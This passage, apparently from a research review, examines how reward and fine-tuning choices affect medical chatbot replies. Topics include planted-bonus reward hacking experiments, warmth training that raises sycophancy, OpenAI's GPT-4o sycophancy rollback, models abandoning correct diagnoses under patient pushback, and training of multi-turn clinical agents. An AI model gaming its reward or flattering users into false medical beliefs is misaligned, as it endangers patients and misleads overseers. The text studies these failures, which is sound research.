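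Strong judges can also share a weakness. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers trained policies against judges that reason before they decide. The policies learned to write replies that also fooled the stronger judge meant to expose them. The Scale AI researchers trained each setting only once, so some differences between their runs could be due to chance. The larger models give some reassurance about verifier error, but the comparison without rubrics has no such repetition.

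Researchers can work around the lack of a trustworthy judge by creating the fault deliberately. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B an ordinary rubric reward plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a reply showed a chosen quirk. The four quirks were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise for the model's own answer, and a fixed format. The researchers recorded the bonus separately, so they could see exactly when the model began optimizing for it instead of the rubric. They tested each quirk on health prompts and on instruction-following prompts, and the model exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations.

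On health prompts, the policy took up blessings at about step 68, the favoured words at step 91 and self-praise at step 460, and it never took up the format. It found a quirk sooner when the quirk already tended to occur in good replies. The final HealthBench scores were:

| Training on health prompts | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 42.8 |
| Rubric reward only | 47.4 |
| With a bonus for certain words | 44.4 |
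| With a bonus for blessings | 43.2 |
| With a bonus for self-praise | 36.1 |

Only self-praise pushed the score below the original policy's. The policies that learned to insert blessings or favoured words still scored higher than before training, and only comparison with the policy trained on the clean reward shows that they missed most of the possible improvement. A test of general chat would not have revealed this shortfall either. On Arena-Hard, the policy with the blessings scored 10.7, against 10.3 for the original and 10.6 for the policy with the clean reward. A half-point bonus for one obvious quirk is cruder than a real verifier's preferences, which are mixed together and probably weaker. The experiment shows that a faulty reward can cause the loss, but not how large the loss is in ordinary training.

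### What has helped

The simplest remedy is a better verifier. In the Scale AI medical runs, replacing GPT-4o-mini with gpt-oss-120b as the verifier reduced the fall in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95, as rated by GPT-5.4 without a rubric. Quality still fell because a better verifier can't add criteria that the rubric lacks.

Stopping training earlier also helps, if the developer knows when to stop. The Scale AI researchers found a signal for this that needs no outside judge. They give the policy the rubric, have it write replies, and measure how much less probable those replies become when the rubric is removed. This gap narrows while training is working, because the policy is learning to write such replies without the rubric. In their runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and with the weak verifier it stopped narrowing at about the time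 the panel's score stopped improving. But the panel's score is itself based on the rubric, so tracking the gap doesn't protect against anything the rubric omits.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) left out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no single criterion counted toward the reward every time. Training used medical prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the replies to HealthBench-Hard. Without dropout, Claude's score for an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at 31.2 around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same replies kept climbing to 72. Dropping about half the criteria raised Claude's average score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2 to 30.1, and from 23.2 to 26.2 for a 4-billion-parameter policy, but hardly changed the peaks. Stopping the ordinary run at its best point would have done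 at least as well for the larger policy, but finding that point required a judge that costs 20 times as much as the verifier.

Fan and Yoon try to prevent empty credit directly. For each criterion, their verifier scores whether the reply fulfils it, whether the reply contains the required content, and whether evidence supports it, and counts only the lowest score. A small model must also be able to answer factual questions from the reply alone. HealthBench-Hard scores rose by 2.5 to 3.2 points across several base models. Their method also rewrites vague criteria and adjusts the weights during training, so the gain can't be attributed to the verifier and the small-model check alone.

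*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes rewriting the checklist as two to five broad requirements, each with a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. This raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 36.8 and coverage from 32.1 to 35.0. The paper also tested adding a criterion that the reply should answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. This brought appropriateness to 43.1, still well below the original policy's 54.1.

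Only one approach in that study beat the original model on both measures, and it didn't use a reward. The researchers fine-tuned the model to imitate replies that had already been selected for high rubric scores, and appropriateness rose to 66.3. However, the model's score on a medical exam test fell by nearly six points. Still, the result suggests that the rubrics can identify good replies, and that the trouble starts when a policy has hundreds of training steps to learn what they score too highly.

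Developers can also look for the problem during training. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an automated agent that reads training logs without access to the hidden bonus. It detected all six cases of exploitation and placed the start of each within six steps of the range the researchers had worked out from the hidden scores. Developers would still need a way to correct the problem, and Gupta and Joshi caution that researchers have usually tested a remedy against only one kind of error, on one task or a few models.

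### Is this what happened to the chat-trained policies?

After WildChat training with the two-trial rubrics of Yang and colleagues, completeness on HealthBench-Hard rose by three to five points, while accuracy rose by at most 1.4. This resembles the Scale AI result, but it could also have happened because chat training seems to teach general habits, such as organising an answer. Those habits could raise completeness while leaving accuracy almost flat, and the patient would be better off.

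We can't use the accuracy scores to decide between the two. In the Scale AI run, the policy avoided the errors named in HealthBench's absence-based criteria about 71% of the time both before and after training, yet the panel's rating of factual correctness fell. Physicians can write penalties only for the mistakes they expect, and a longer reply has more room for unexpected ones.

Some details suggest that the chat-trained policies exploited their reward less. One of the two WildChat studies used gpt-oss-120b as its verifier, the model that kept exploitation low in the Scale AI runs. Chat rubrics may also reward empty content less. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, naming an item without analysing it added 2.4 points under dialogue rubrics, compared with 7.3 under medical ones. A policy trained on the dialogue prompts became more repetitive, and its appropriateness on such prompts fell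 by about seven points, but two judges without a rubric preferred its replies to the original model's. The paper didn't test that policy on clinical conversations.

The short training in the WildChat studies doesn't rule out the possibility that advice gets worse as the clinical score rises. Yang and colleagues' policies received fewer than 50 updates, but under the medical reward in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 by step 50. A mild version of this problem seems more likely than a collapse or no effect, but that is a guess based on related experiments.

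Researchers could settle much of this question by comparing replies to the same health prompts from before and after chat training. They could count the claims and the false claims in each reply, and note how far down the urgent advice appears. Physicians could then choose the better reply without seeing a rubric. If the replies became more complete without more false claims or buried advice, the higher score would reflect a real improvement. If those problems became more common, researchers could repeat the training with the same WildChat prompts and criteria, but give credit only when a reply meets every criterion in a group. Better clinical replies would then suggest that the problem came from how the chat reward adds up its criteria, since nothing else would have changed.

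## Can training for a warm or agreeable manner make medical answers less reliable?

The rewards discussed so far mostly concern the content of replies, but developers also train models on tone, and many want their assistant to sound warm. The danger for patients is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy. The man with the tight chest would like to hear that he has heartburn, and a model that has learned to please users may tell him so.

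### Five models trained to sound warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models of different sizes, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o. They sampled 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of people's chats with ChatGPT, equally across creative, technical, factual and other kinds of request. They told GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing the content, then trained the five models to imitate the rewritten replies. This is supervised fine-tuning, which involves no reward because the model learns from examples and its own replies aren't scored.

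The researchers then compared each original model with its warm version on four sets of questions with known answers. One set used medical exam questions from MedQA, reworded to sound like chat. For example, "a 15-year-old boy" became "my brother, a 15-year-old". The models answered in their own words, and GPT-4o graded the answers.

The warm models' error rate was 8.6 percentage points higher on medical questions, 8.4 points higher on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which presumably refers to the worse combinations of model and message, since none of the four averages reaches 10.

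The gap also depended on what else the user wrote. The researchers added a sentence to each question that expressed a feeling, an attitude to the model or the importance of the answer, and in some versions a wrong guess at the answer:

| What the user added | Extra errors by the warm models, in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| High or low stakes | 7.4 |
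| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These figures cover all four sets of questions, only one of them medical. But patients often write when they are upset and already have a theory about what is wrong, and warm models did worst with messages like that. The Oxford Internet Institute's April 2026 summary of the paper gives a medical example. Asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, most models reply that this is a myth, but a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response" to a heart attack.

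### Was it the warmth?

Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so the researchers checked for explanations other than warmth. The warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their replies were shorter (734 characters versus 877), but adjusting for length only reduced the average gap from 7.4 points to 7.0.

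In the most informative control, three of the models were trained on the same conversations, but with cold replies that were direct and free of emotion. Their error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below. According to the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), GPT-4o produced the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. Any mistakes introduced when the replies were first made warm would therefore probably have been in both sets, so they are unlikely to explain the difference in error rates between the warm and cold models.

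The preprint also includes the instructions for the warm rewriting, which went beyond a friendly tone. GPT-4o was told to validate the user's feelings and to provide "sincere reassurance and encouragement". In a medical conversation, reassurance can imply that the patient's condition isn't serious, which would be false if the patient is having a heart attack.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, object that the study lacked a control model trained on the same chats with unaltered replies. They ran this control on three models with 8 billion parameters, using 15,870 ShareGPT conversations. MedQA scores fell by 2, 3 and 10 points with the unaltered replies and by 3, 4 and 9 points with warm replies, so nearly all of the decline came from training on the chats rather than from the added warmth.

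This result is also direct evidence about general chat, but it contrasts with the small gains on HealthBench-Hard after reward-driven training on WildChat. MedQA tests exam knowledge, while HealthBench tests advice. The training also differs, because ShareGPT's replies come from an early ChatGPT, so a newer model that imitates them may be copying a weaker one. Reward-driven training instead selects among the model's own replies.

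The two warmth studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Ibrahim and colleagues ran the cold control only on their larger models, so they can't rule out that training on the chats, rather than the warm tone, caused the harm in a model of 8 billion parameters. Shi and colleagues tested no models larger than that. They also used the multiple-choice version of MedQA, which leaves little room for a soft or evasive answer, and the larger warm models of Ibrahim and colleagues also lost little or no accuracy on multiple-choice questions. But Shi and colleagues found little difference between warm and unaltered replies on a second medical test, which had free-text answers. The cold control is still good evidence that tone can affect accuracy in larger models, but it is less certain how much of the 8.6 points on medical questions comes from tone.

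### When users' approval becomes the reward

Fine-tuning with a reward does not necessarily have the same effect as training a model to imitate example replies. The reward may be used to compare a warm false reply with a warm true one, so the outcome depends on whether the reward is higher for the true reply.

Rewarding a model for users' approval may make it more sycophantic. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies, along with changes to memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these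 changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen even if the primary signal doesn't change. Suppose that signal gives 0.8 to a reply telling the man to call an ambulance, and 0.5 to one saying that he knows his own body and can see how he feels tomorrow. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give the first reply 0.4 and the second 0.9. If these ratings make up a tenth of the reward, the ambulance reply scores higher, 0.76 to 0.54. If they make up four tenths, it scores lower, 0.64 to 0.66, and training makes the dangerous reply more likely. OpenAI has not published the weights it actually gave these signals.

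OpenAI's tests before the release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. None of the release checks tested for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. Its safety checks included questions about suicide and health, but these evidently didn't stop the release. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

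OpenAI names mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour as concerns, but doesn't describe any case in which a user was harmed. Its account also doesn't show how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, because OpenAI made several changes at once.

### Experiments with a reward

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO on 30,823 general prompts. To isolate the effect of the reward, they trained two policies for each of 20 values, such as supportiveness, empathy or social harmony. One policy's rubric favoured the value and the other's favoured its opposite. They then counted cases of inappropriate agreement, in which a policy endorsed a claim or self-assessment that called for correction.

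The rate averaged 39.9% with the favouring rubrics, 36.9% with the opposing ones and 37.9% with a neutral judge. For all 20 values, the rate was higher with the favouring rubric than with the opposing one. The gap between the two grew from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.1 at step 250 and 3.0 at step 1,000, and it was still growing when training ended. At that pace, the effect would have been very small in the WildChat policies, which had fewer than 50 updates. A commercial model trained for much longer could drift further.

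The experiment shows that a rubric can cause sycophancy, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens, because the researchers had searched for values that would make a judge favour sycophantic replies. When they picked 20 values at random, the effects went in both directions. Much seems to depend on how the rubric defines each value. Claude Opus wrote the criteria from instructions that didn't mention sycophancy, yet its criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A developer who asked a model for a rubric about kindness, and didn't read it closely, could end up with a similar rule.

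Human preferences may also push models toward agreement, though weakly. Chatbot Arena voters chose the more agreeable reply in 28% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 20%, and the rest were ties. The gap of about 9 points widened to 16 when the user's claim had serious consequences. In another dataset, built to represent diverse values across five countries, the gap was only 1.5 points. How much a reward model trained on such votes favored agreement would depend on who voted.

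Unlike the work described above, a small experiment by Shi and colleagues tested medical answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using GRPO on 3,000 prompts in which people describe emotional situations, with a reward based mainly on a judge's rating for empathy. The model's empathy score on counselling questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. Its medical knowledge stayed roughly intact. Its MedQA score rose from 61% to 63%, or about ten questions out of 500, and its score on a second medical test fell by one point. However, its scores for trivia recall and a measure of honesty each fell by 6 points. The researchers trained the model only once, and they tested it with an instruction to avoid emotional language, which may have hidden some of the training's effects.

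### What happens when the patient objects

A patient can also argue with a correct answer. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested this in five open models with 500 consumer health questions, each paired with a plausible false claim that a physician had checked. In some trials, the user stated the false claim along with the question. In others, the model answered first, and the user challenged the answer only if it was correct. The study also varied the user's stated profession, whether the user cited invented evidence, and whether the model's instructions contained the verified answer. Ten repetitions of each combination gave 1.2 million trials.

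The models adopted the false claim in 2.5% of trials when it came with the question and 7.0% when it came as a challenge. After a challenge, the rate ranged from 0.4% for GPT-OSS-120B to 14.1% for a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Including the verified answer in the instructions reduced the average only from 7.8% to 6.3%. The models gave in to 9.0% of challenges from users who said they were physicians, compared with 5.1% from laypeople, so they are less likely to correct a mistaken clinician than a mistaken layperson.

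Several fake sources raised the rate from 2.0% to 3.1% when they came with the question, but lowered it from 8.7% to 5.7% when they came as a challenge. The written reasoning of two of the models suggests why the effects differed. After a first answer, these models spent more of their reasoning on checking the user's evidence. They gave in most often when they re-examined their own answer instead, and abandoned the correct answer about 77% of the time when this took up more than 40% of their reasoning. This is only a correlation, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its reply.

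Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, pushed harder. They tested ten commercial models on 897 diagnostic cases and 1,000 yes-no-maybe questions about biomedical research, and objected four times in a row. With the man with the tight chest, the objections might run: "I'm confused, it's only a bit tight." "But heart attacks hurt much more than this." "My brother had the same thing and it was indigestion." "Honestly, I don't trust a chatbot on this." The table gives the percentage of cases in which a model still held to its first answer:

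| Model | Diagnosis, after one objection | Diagnosis, after four | Research question, after one | Research question, after four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.9 | 94.2 | 83.5 | 38.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.2 | 81.3 | 89.7 | 49.7 |
| GPT-5 | 93.0 | 83.3 | 62.0 | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o | 73.6 | 38.6 | 44.8 | 7.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.1 | 16.1 | 53.4 | 15.5 |

Newer models have since replaced all of these. The rates are far higher than those of Ping and colleagues partly because Kim and colleagues counted any change of answer as giving in, even when it improved a wrong first answer. The choice of judge also affected the rates. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the objections and judged whether a model had changed its answer. When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 500 of the cases instead, every model appeared to change its answer less often.

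On the research questions, most models gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones. GPT-5 dropped 88% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Part of this gap may be because models tended to keep the answer "maybe" once they had chosen it, and "maybe" is easy to defend but probably wrong on most questions. *MedPRESS* (2026) also found frequent unsafe agreement in 600 five-turn dialogues where patients press for a treatment or defend their own remedies. Instructions to the model only partly reduced it.

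These three studies tested finished models, so they can't show that chat training caused the behaviour. Kim and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback is the cause. The large differences between companies' models fit that explanation, but those models also differ in many other ways. Ibrahim and colleagues measured an effect of training, but only on single questions. To find out whether chat training causes the behaviour, someone would have to challenge the same model over several turns of a medical conversation, before and after that training.

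### Can a model be both kind and accurate?

Kim and colleagues found the same polite phrases in models that kept their diagnosis after a user objected and in models that switched to the user's, so politeness alone doesn't make a model switch. Gemini 2.5 Pro called one objection "an excellent point" and then explained why its diagnosis still fitted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 opened in much the same way but then argued for the user's diagnosis.

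Shi and colleagues found something similar when they changed only a model's instructions, without any training. They measured accuracy on MedQA in per cent and empathy on counselling questions on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Instruction | GPT-4o-mini, MedQA | GPT-4o-mini, empathy | Llama-3.1-8B, MedQA | Llama-3.1-8B, empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise, no emotional language | 75.6 | 3.67 | 55.0 | 3.47 |
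| Be warm, like a close friend | 73.2 | 4.34 | 42.6 | 4.67 |
| Accuracy first, warmth where appropriate | 76.6 | 3.79 | 58.6 | 3.78 |

Putting accuracy first made both models slightly more accurate and empathetic than the plain instruction did. But they lost most of the extra warmth, so some trade-off remained, and it was much steeper for the weaker model. Training on a mixture that included medical questions gave less consistent results. When the replies were warm throughout, MedQA scores stayed within two points of the original scores for all three models, but one model's empathy score fell.

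Patients also need more than accuracy. Shi and colleagues point out that a model that is too cold may fail people who come for emotional support. A frightened patient who feels dismissed might also leave out a symptom or stop reading before the advice to call an ambulance. That is a plausible reason to want a kind manner, but none of these experiments measured what happened to patients. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, but did not test, rewarding warmth and accuracy together or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists.

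## Does a good single reply predict a safe consultation?

A good single reply is only weak evidence of a safe consultation. In HealthBench's fixed conversations, somebody else has already asked the questions. In an interactive test, the model must ask them itself, and any fact it fails to ask about stays missing from every later turn. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) separates three parts of an agent's behaviour: which information it requests, when it stops requesting it, and what it does afterwards. A fixed conversation mostly tests the last of these.

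A case in *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters. Wendi, who is 33, has had swollen lips since late last night, without hives or itching. If the model asks about medication, she mentions "a blood pressure pill", but she names it only if asked. The pill is lisinopril, which she started two weeks ago, and it is causing the swelling. She needs to stop taking it and go to an emergency department, because the swelling can spread to her airway.

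Suppose a model asks Wendi about her breathing, new foods and insect stings, but never asks which pill she takes. It then replies, "This looks like a mild allergic reaction. Take an antihistamine, keep taking your usual medication, and call an ambulance if your tongue swells or you have trouble breathing." A grader who saw only the transcript might well score this reply highly, because it is clear, includes warning signs and fits everything in the transcript. But if Wendi follows the advice, she will keep taking the drug that is causing the swelling, and antihistamines do little for this kind of swelling. The model made its mistake several turns earlier, when it moved on without asking which pill she takes.

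### How interactive tests work

An interactive test starts with a hidden case file containing the patient's symptoms, history, medication and diagnosis. The tested model receives only an opening complaint or a short briefing. A second language model, the patient simulator, uses the file to play the patient and answer the tested model's questions. The conversation ends when the tested model gives its final answer or reaches a turn limit.

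Simulators differ in how hard they make this. In *ATPO* (Cao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), the simulator answers from a list of facts and otherwise replies that the patient cannot answer. Liévin and colleagues use a less cooperative simulator, which answers only the first of several questions asked together, keeps its replies under about 50 words, and adapts its vocabulary to the patient's health literacy. In some cases it plays down an emergency and resists advice to call 911.

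The scoring can cover the outcome, the questions, or both. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *KlinikeBench*, had clinicians write 333 cases, each with a list of topics the model must raise and actions it must take, such as ordering a test. A topic counts only if the model asks about it, even if the patient volunteers the information. The model has 32 steps, counting both messages and actions. It passes a case only if it gets everything right, including the diagnosis. Four of the 31 models they tested appear here, with scores in per cent:

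| Model | Correct diagnosis | Required topics raised | Cases with all required actions | Cases passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.7 | 89.9 | 44.1 | 29.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.4 | 88.0 | 39.3 | 24.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2 | 73.5 | 53.2 | 23.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 29.4 | 87.8 | 13.8 | 8.1 |

No model passed more cases than Claude Opus 5. The pass rates are low partly because the rule is strict. A model that raises each of four required topics with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, raises all four only 66% of the time. Some omissions are also probably harmless departures from one clinician's list. Even so, a correct diagnosis was clearly a poor guide to whether the model had done the rest of the work.

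Fang and colleagues also gave several models the patient's history in writing and asked for a diagnosis straight away. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 63.9% and GPT-5.4 about 67%, but this gap of three or four points didn't predict how far apart they would be in conversation. There the gap was 51 points, because GPT-5.4 improved by 12.9 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro fell by 34.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro raised nearly as many of the required topics as Claude Opus 5, so a failure to ask questions doesn't explain its fall. It may have handled the tools badly or failed to settle on a diagnosis. The conversational version also let models order tests, which may be why some of them did better there.

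*AIPatient Arena* (2026) tested models on simulated patients built from the health records of 437 people. The models repeated questions, left out patients' past medical history and handled uncertainty poorly.

### Teaching a model which question to ask

Telling a model that it may ask questions often does not make its answers more accurate. Cao and colleagues turned medical exam questions into conversations by hiding most of the facts. They compared each model's accuracy when it answered immediately with its accuracy when it could talk to a simulator for up to eight turns, including the final answer. Across three models and three tests, being able to ask questions lowered accuracy in seven of nine comparisons, although some of the differences were tiny. The largest drop was for Qwen3-4B, from 41.5% to 31.6%.

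Training helped the policies, which first imitated 1,269 good dialogues and then trained on 14,256 cases with a reward that depended only on the final answer: 3 points if it was correct, 0 if it was wrong and −1 if its format was invalid. Ordinary GRPO reinforces even a pointless question if the consultation ends in a correct answer. ATPO instead estimates the value of each question. A second network, the critic, predicts the final reward before the question and again after the patient's answer, and the difference between the two predictions is the question's advantage.

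Imagine that the critic expects a reward of 1.2 before the model's next question to Wendi, which corresponds to a 40% chance of a correct answer. With invented figures, three possible questions might compare like this:

| Question | Expected reward after her answer | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| What is the blood pressure pill called? | 2.1 | +0.9 |
| Have you eaten anything new? | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| Do you exercise? | 1.0 | −0.2 |

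The policy drafts four possible messages at each turn. Training follows all four when the critic's predictions look inaccurate or the messages have very different expected rewards. Otherwise, it usually follows one chosen at random, which saves computation for the turns where the choice matters.

On 1,268 conversations based on MedQA, the average accuracy over five runs was:

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
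|---|---|---|
| Answering immediately | 44.94 | 45.22 |
| Permission to ask questions | 40.11 | 46.03 |
| Imitating good dialogues | 47.15 | 53.75 |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 51.17 | 57.92 |
| Imitation, then ATPO | 55.47 | 64.07 |

GPT-4o scored 63.15 when it could ask questions, so the small trained model roughly matched it. The share of the small model's questions that the simulator could answer also rose during training. This is a sign that the model learned to ask better questions, but it may partly have learned which facts exam writers tend to include. The model also chose from a list of possible answers, which patients don't provide, and the test didn't count dangerous advice.

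### Training on whole consultations

Liévin and colleagues at Google trained Gemini 3.5 Flash on consultations of up to 60 patient turns. After talking to the patient, the model had to submit a diagnosis, an urgency level, a management plan and clinical notes. The training set contained about 57,000 simulated cases, including 5,000 with an important hidden fact, such as the name of Wendi's pill, and 2,583 with patients whose behaviour made safe care difficult.

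The reward combines six scores between 0 and 1 and then subtracts penalties:

R = 3 × (3/9 management + 2/9 diagnosis + 1/9 history-taking + 1/9 communication + 1/9 documentation + 1/9 style) − penalties

Small merits can't make up for a dangerous action here, though they can in the rubrics that only add up criteria. A model that scored 0.9 on all six parts would get 2.7 points. A contraindicated action subtracts 3 points, which would bring the total to −0.3. Telling Wendi to continue lisinopril could well be such an action. Missing a warning sign also subtracts 3 points, but only in the cases with difficult patients, which made up about 2% of training.

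The researchers tested the policy on new cases from the same generator, which they call in-domain, and on several outside tests. The outside tests are all clinical, so "out-of-domain" in the table means an unfamiliar kind of clinical case. For a policy trained on chat, any clinical case is out-of-domain.

| Test | Domain | Cases | Measure | Original | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telehealth | in | 200 | good diagnosis | 86.4% | 88.4% |
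| Difficult patients | in | 200 | good diagnosis | 81.0% | 88.0% |
| AMIE Mx, three visits per patient | out | 120 | management reasoning | 80.1% | 88.4% |
| Cancer care | out | 300 | cases where it scored higher | 18.6% | 42.9% |
| AgentClinic, exam cases | out | 215 | correct diagnosis | 81.4% | 85.6% |
| AgentClinic, hospital records | out | 200 | correct diagnosis | 53.5% | 60.0% |
| CRAFT-MD, own questions and free answer | out | 1,273 | correct diagnosis | 58.1% | 62.8% |
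| AMIE Telehealth, automatic grading | out | 299 | clinical rubric, 1 to 5 | 3.93 | 4.43 |
| AMIE Telehealth, physicians' choice | out | 97 | preferred overall | 10.3% | 87.6% |

Every result in the table favours the trained policy, but the gains on AgentClinic and CRAFT-MD were not statistically significant. The physicians' preference is the most convincing result, because they didn't know which model was which and the graders used in training weren't involved. The physicians preferred the trained policy's information-gathering in 90.7% of cases. They usually saw no difference in the safety of the management plans, and preferred the original model's plan on safety in only 3.1% of cases.

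CRAFT-MD also tests whether training improved the model's questioning in particular. The original model diagnosed 81.3% of cases correctly when it read the complete case and 58.1% when it had to ask for the facts. After training, these figures were 84.5% and 62.8%. Most of the improvement on conversations was therefore matched by an improvement on written cases, and the gap shrank only from 23.2 percentage points to 21.7, even after extensive practice at asking for the facts.

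The failure counts matter more for reliability. With difficult patients, the policy failed to ask a critical question in 65.5% of consultations before training and 43.5% after, and it missed a warning sign in 45.5% before and 31.5% after. The rate of advice that was not urgent enough barely changed, from 4.0% to 4.5%, so the policy gathered more information without becoming measurably better at sending people to emergency care. These counts come from the same kind of automatic grader that supplied the reward, and Liévin and colleagues report that it was biased in favour of the trained policy.

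Asking more questions isn't always safer, either. In a case of a suspected transient ischaemic attack, a temporary blockage of blood to the brain, the original model quickly advised emergency care but invented a medical history for its notes. The trained policy asked about risk factors for ten turns first. The researchers judge that this caused no meaningful delay, but the man with the tight chest would need an ambulance before answering such questions.

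### Would the gains survive a different patient?

A model that practises with one simulator might learn patterns specific to that simulator, such as which phrasing makes it reveal a fact. Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026), in *TherapyGym*, checked for this with a therapy chatbot. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on simulated sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy, with five messages from each side per session. Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the reward by scoring nine therapy skills and subtracting a penalty for safety failures, such as ignoring a crisis. When two therapists rated the models without knowing which was which, average skill rose with training from 0.15 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the rate of safety failures fell from 0.38 to 0.20.

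The researchers then replaced the training simulator with two others, Consistent MI and SimPatient, and ran 20 sessions for each combination of model and simulator. The skill scores here cover all 11 skills on the scale:

| Patient simulator | Skill, original | Skill, trained | Safety failures, original | Safety failures, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent MI | 0.193 | 0.585 | 8.75% | 0% |
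| SimPatient | 0.161 | 0.620 | 16.25% | 3.75% |

The improvement did not depend on the training simulator. It also extended to two skills the reward had left out. One of them, helping patients reach their own conclusions, rose from below 0.1 to above 0.7 with both simulators. Huang and colleagues say the results don't establish that the policy would work with real patients, relieve their symptoms or be clinically effective. The automatic judge that supplied the training reward also scored these sessions. However, in a separate check, two judges from other companies and an outside clinician also rated the trained policy higher.

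The safety figures are weaker evidence than the skill scores. A model that failed in one session in ten would still complete 20 sessions without a failure about 12% of the time. The automatic judge also put the original model's failure rate at 38% with the usual simulator, but at 9% and 16% with the two replacements. Swapping simulators can therefore confirm that training helped, but the actual failure rate remains very uncertain.

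Cao and colleagues tried a milder change, replacing Qwen3-8B with the larger Llama-3.3-70B as the simulator. The 8-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on MedQA fell only slightly, from 64.07% to 63.93%. But both simulators answered from the same lists of facts, so this mainly tested whether the policy had adapted to one model's wording.

It is also hard to tell how realistic a simulator is. In a study by Fang and colleagues, thirty clinicians gave simulated patients 3.76 out of 5 for human-likeness, but gave conversations adapted from real patient records only 3.45. Perhaps the simulated patients were very good, but the ratings may also reflect how clinicians expect patients to sound in writing.

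In *TherapyGym*, the choice of what to reward affected safety more than the choice of simulator affected the benefits of training. Training without the safety penalty still raised skill from 0.16 to 0.53, but safety failures increased from 0.38 to 0.43. The resulting policy failed to address a crisis in 70% of sessions, compared with 10% when training included the penalty. The automatic judge raises many false alarms about crises, so the true rates are probably lower, but false alarms can't easily explain such a large difference. The penalty was small, as missing a crisis lowered the reward by 0.1, less than losing a single point on one of the nine seven-level skill scales.

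### When a consultation turns into a monologue

Reward training can also reduce a conversation with several steps to one long reply. *Healthcare AI GYM for Medical Agents* (2026) trained policies on more than 3,600 clinical tasks, with 135 tools for actions such as looking up evidence or calculating a severity score. With ordinary GRPO, the policies used the tools less and less while their replies kept growing towards the length limit.

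The paper attributes this to a reward that arrives only at the end and gives every turn equal credit. Covering every possibility in one reply is easier to learn than choosing a good question, waiting for the answer and using it. As the policy asks for less information, it writes more to compensate, which leaves less room for further turns. With Wendi, such a policy might list twelve causes of swollen lips, including blood pressure pills, without finding out that she takes lisinopril.

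To prevent this, the researchers added a teacher, a slowly updated copy of the policy that is given hints about whether the attempt succeeded. Training moves the policy towards the teacher's outputs at every turn instead of waiting for the final result. Policies trained this way kept using about seven turns and scored an average of 3.9 points higher across 18 tests than a baseline without reward training.

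Cao and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they changed how ATPO trained its critic. The critic's predictions became unreliable, and the policy stopped asking questions and went back to answering in one turn. With the policy of Liévin and colleagues, by contrast, the typical consultation grew from about 18 turns to 23. Without a penalty for consultations of more than 30 turns, the policy tended to work through exhaustive lists of symptoms. This kind of training therefore risks collapse but doesn't always cause it, and it can also lead a model to ask too many questions.

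### What about training on general chat?

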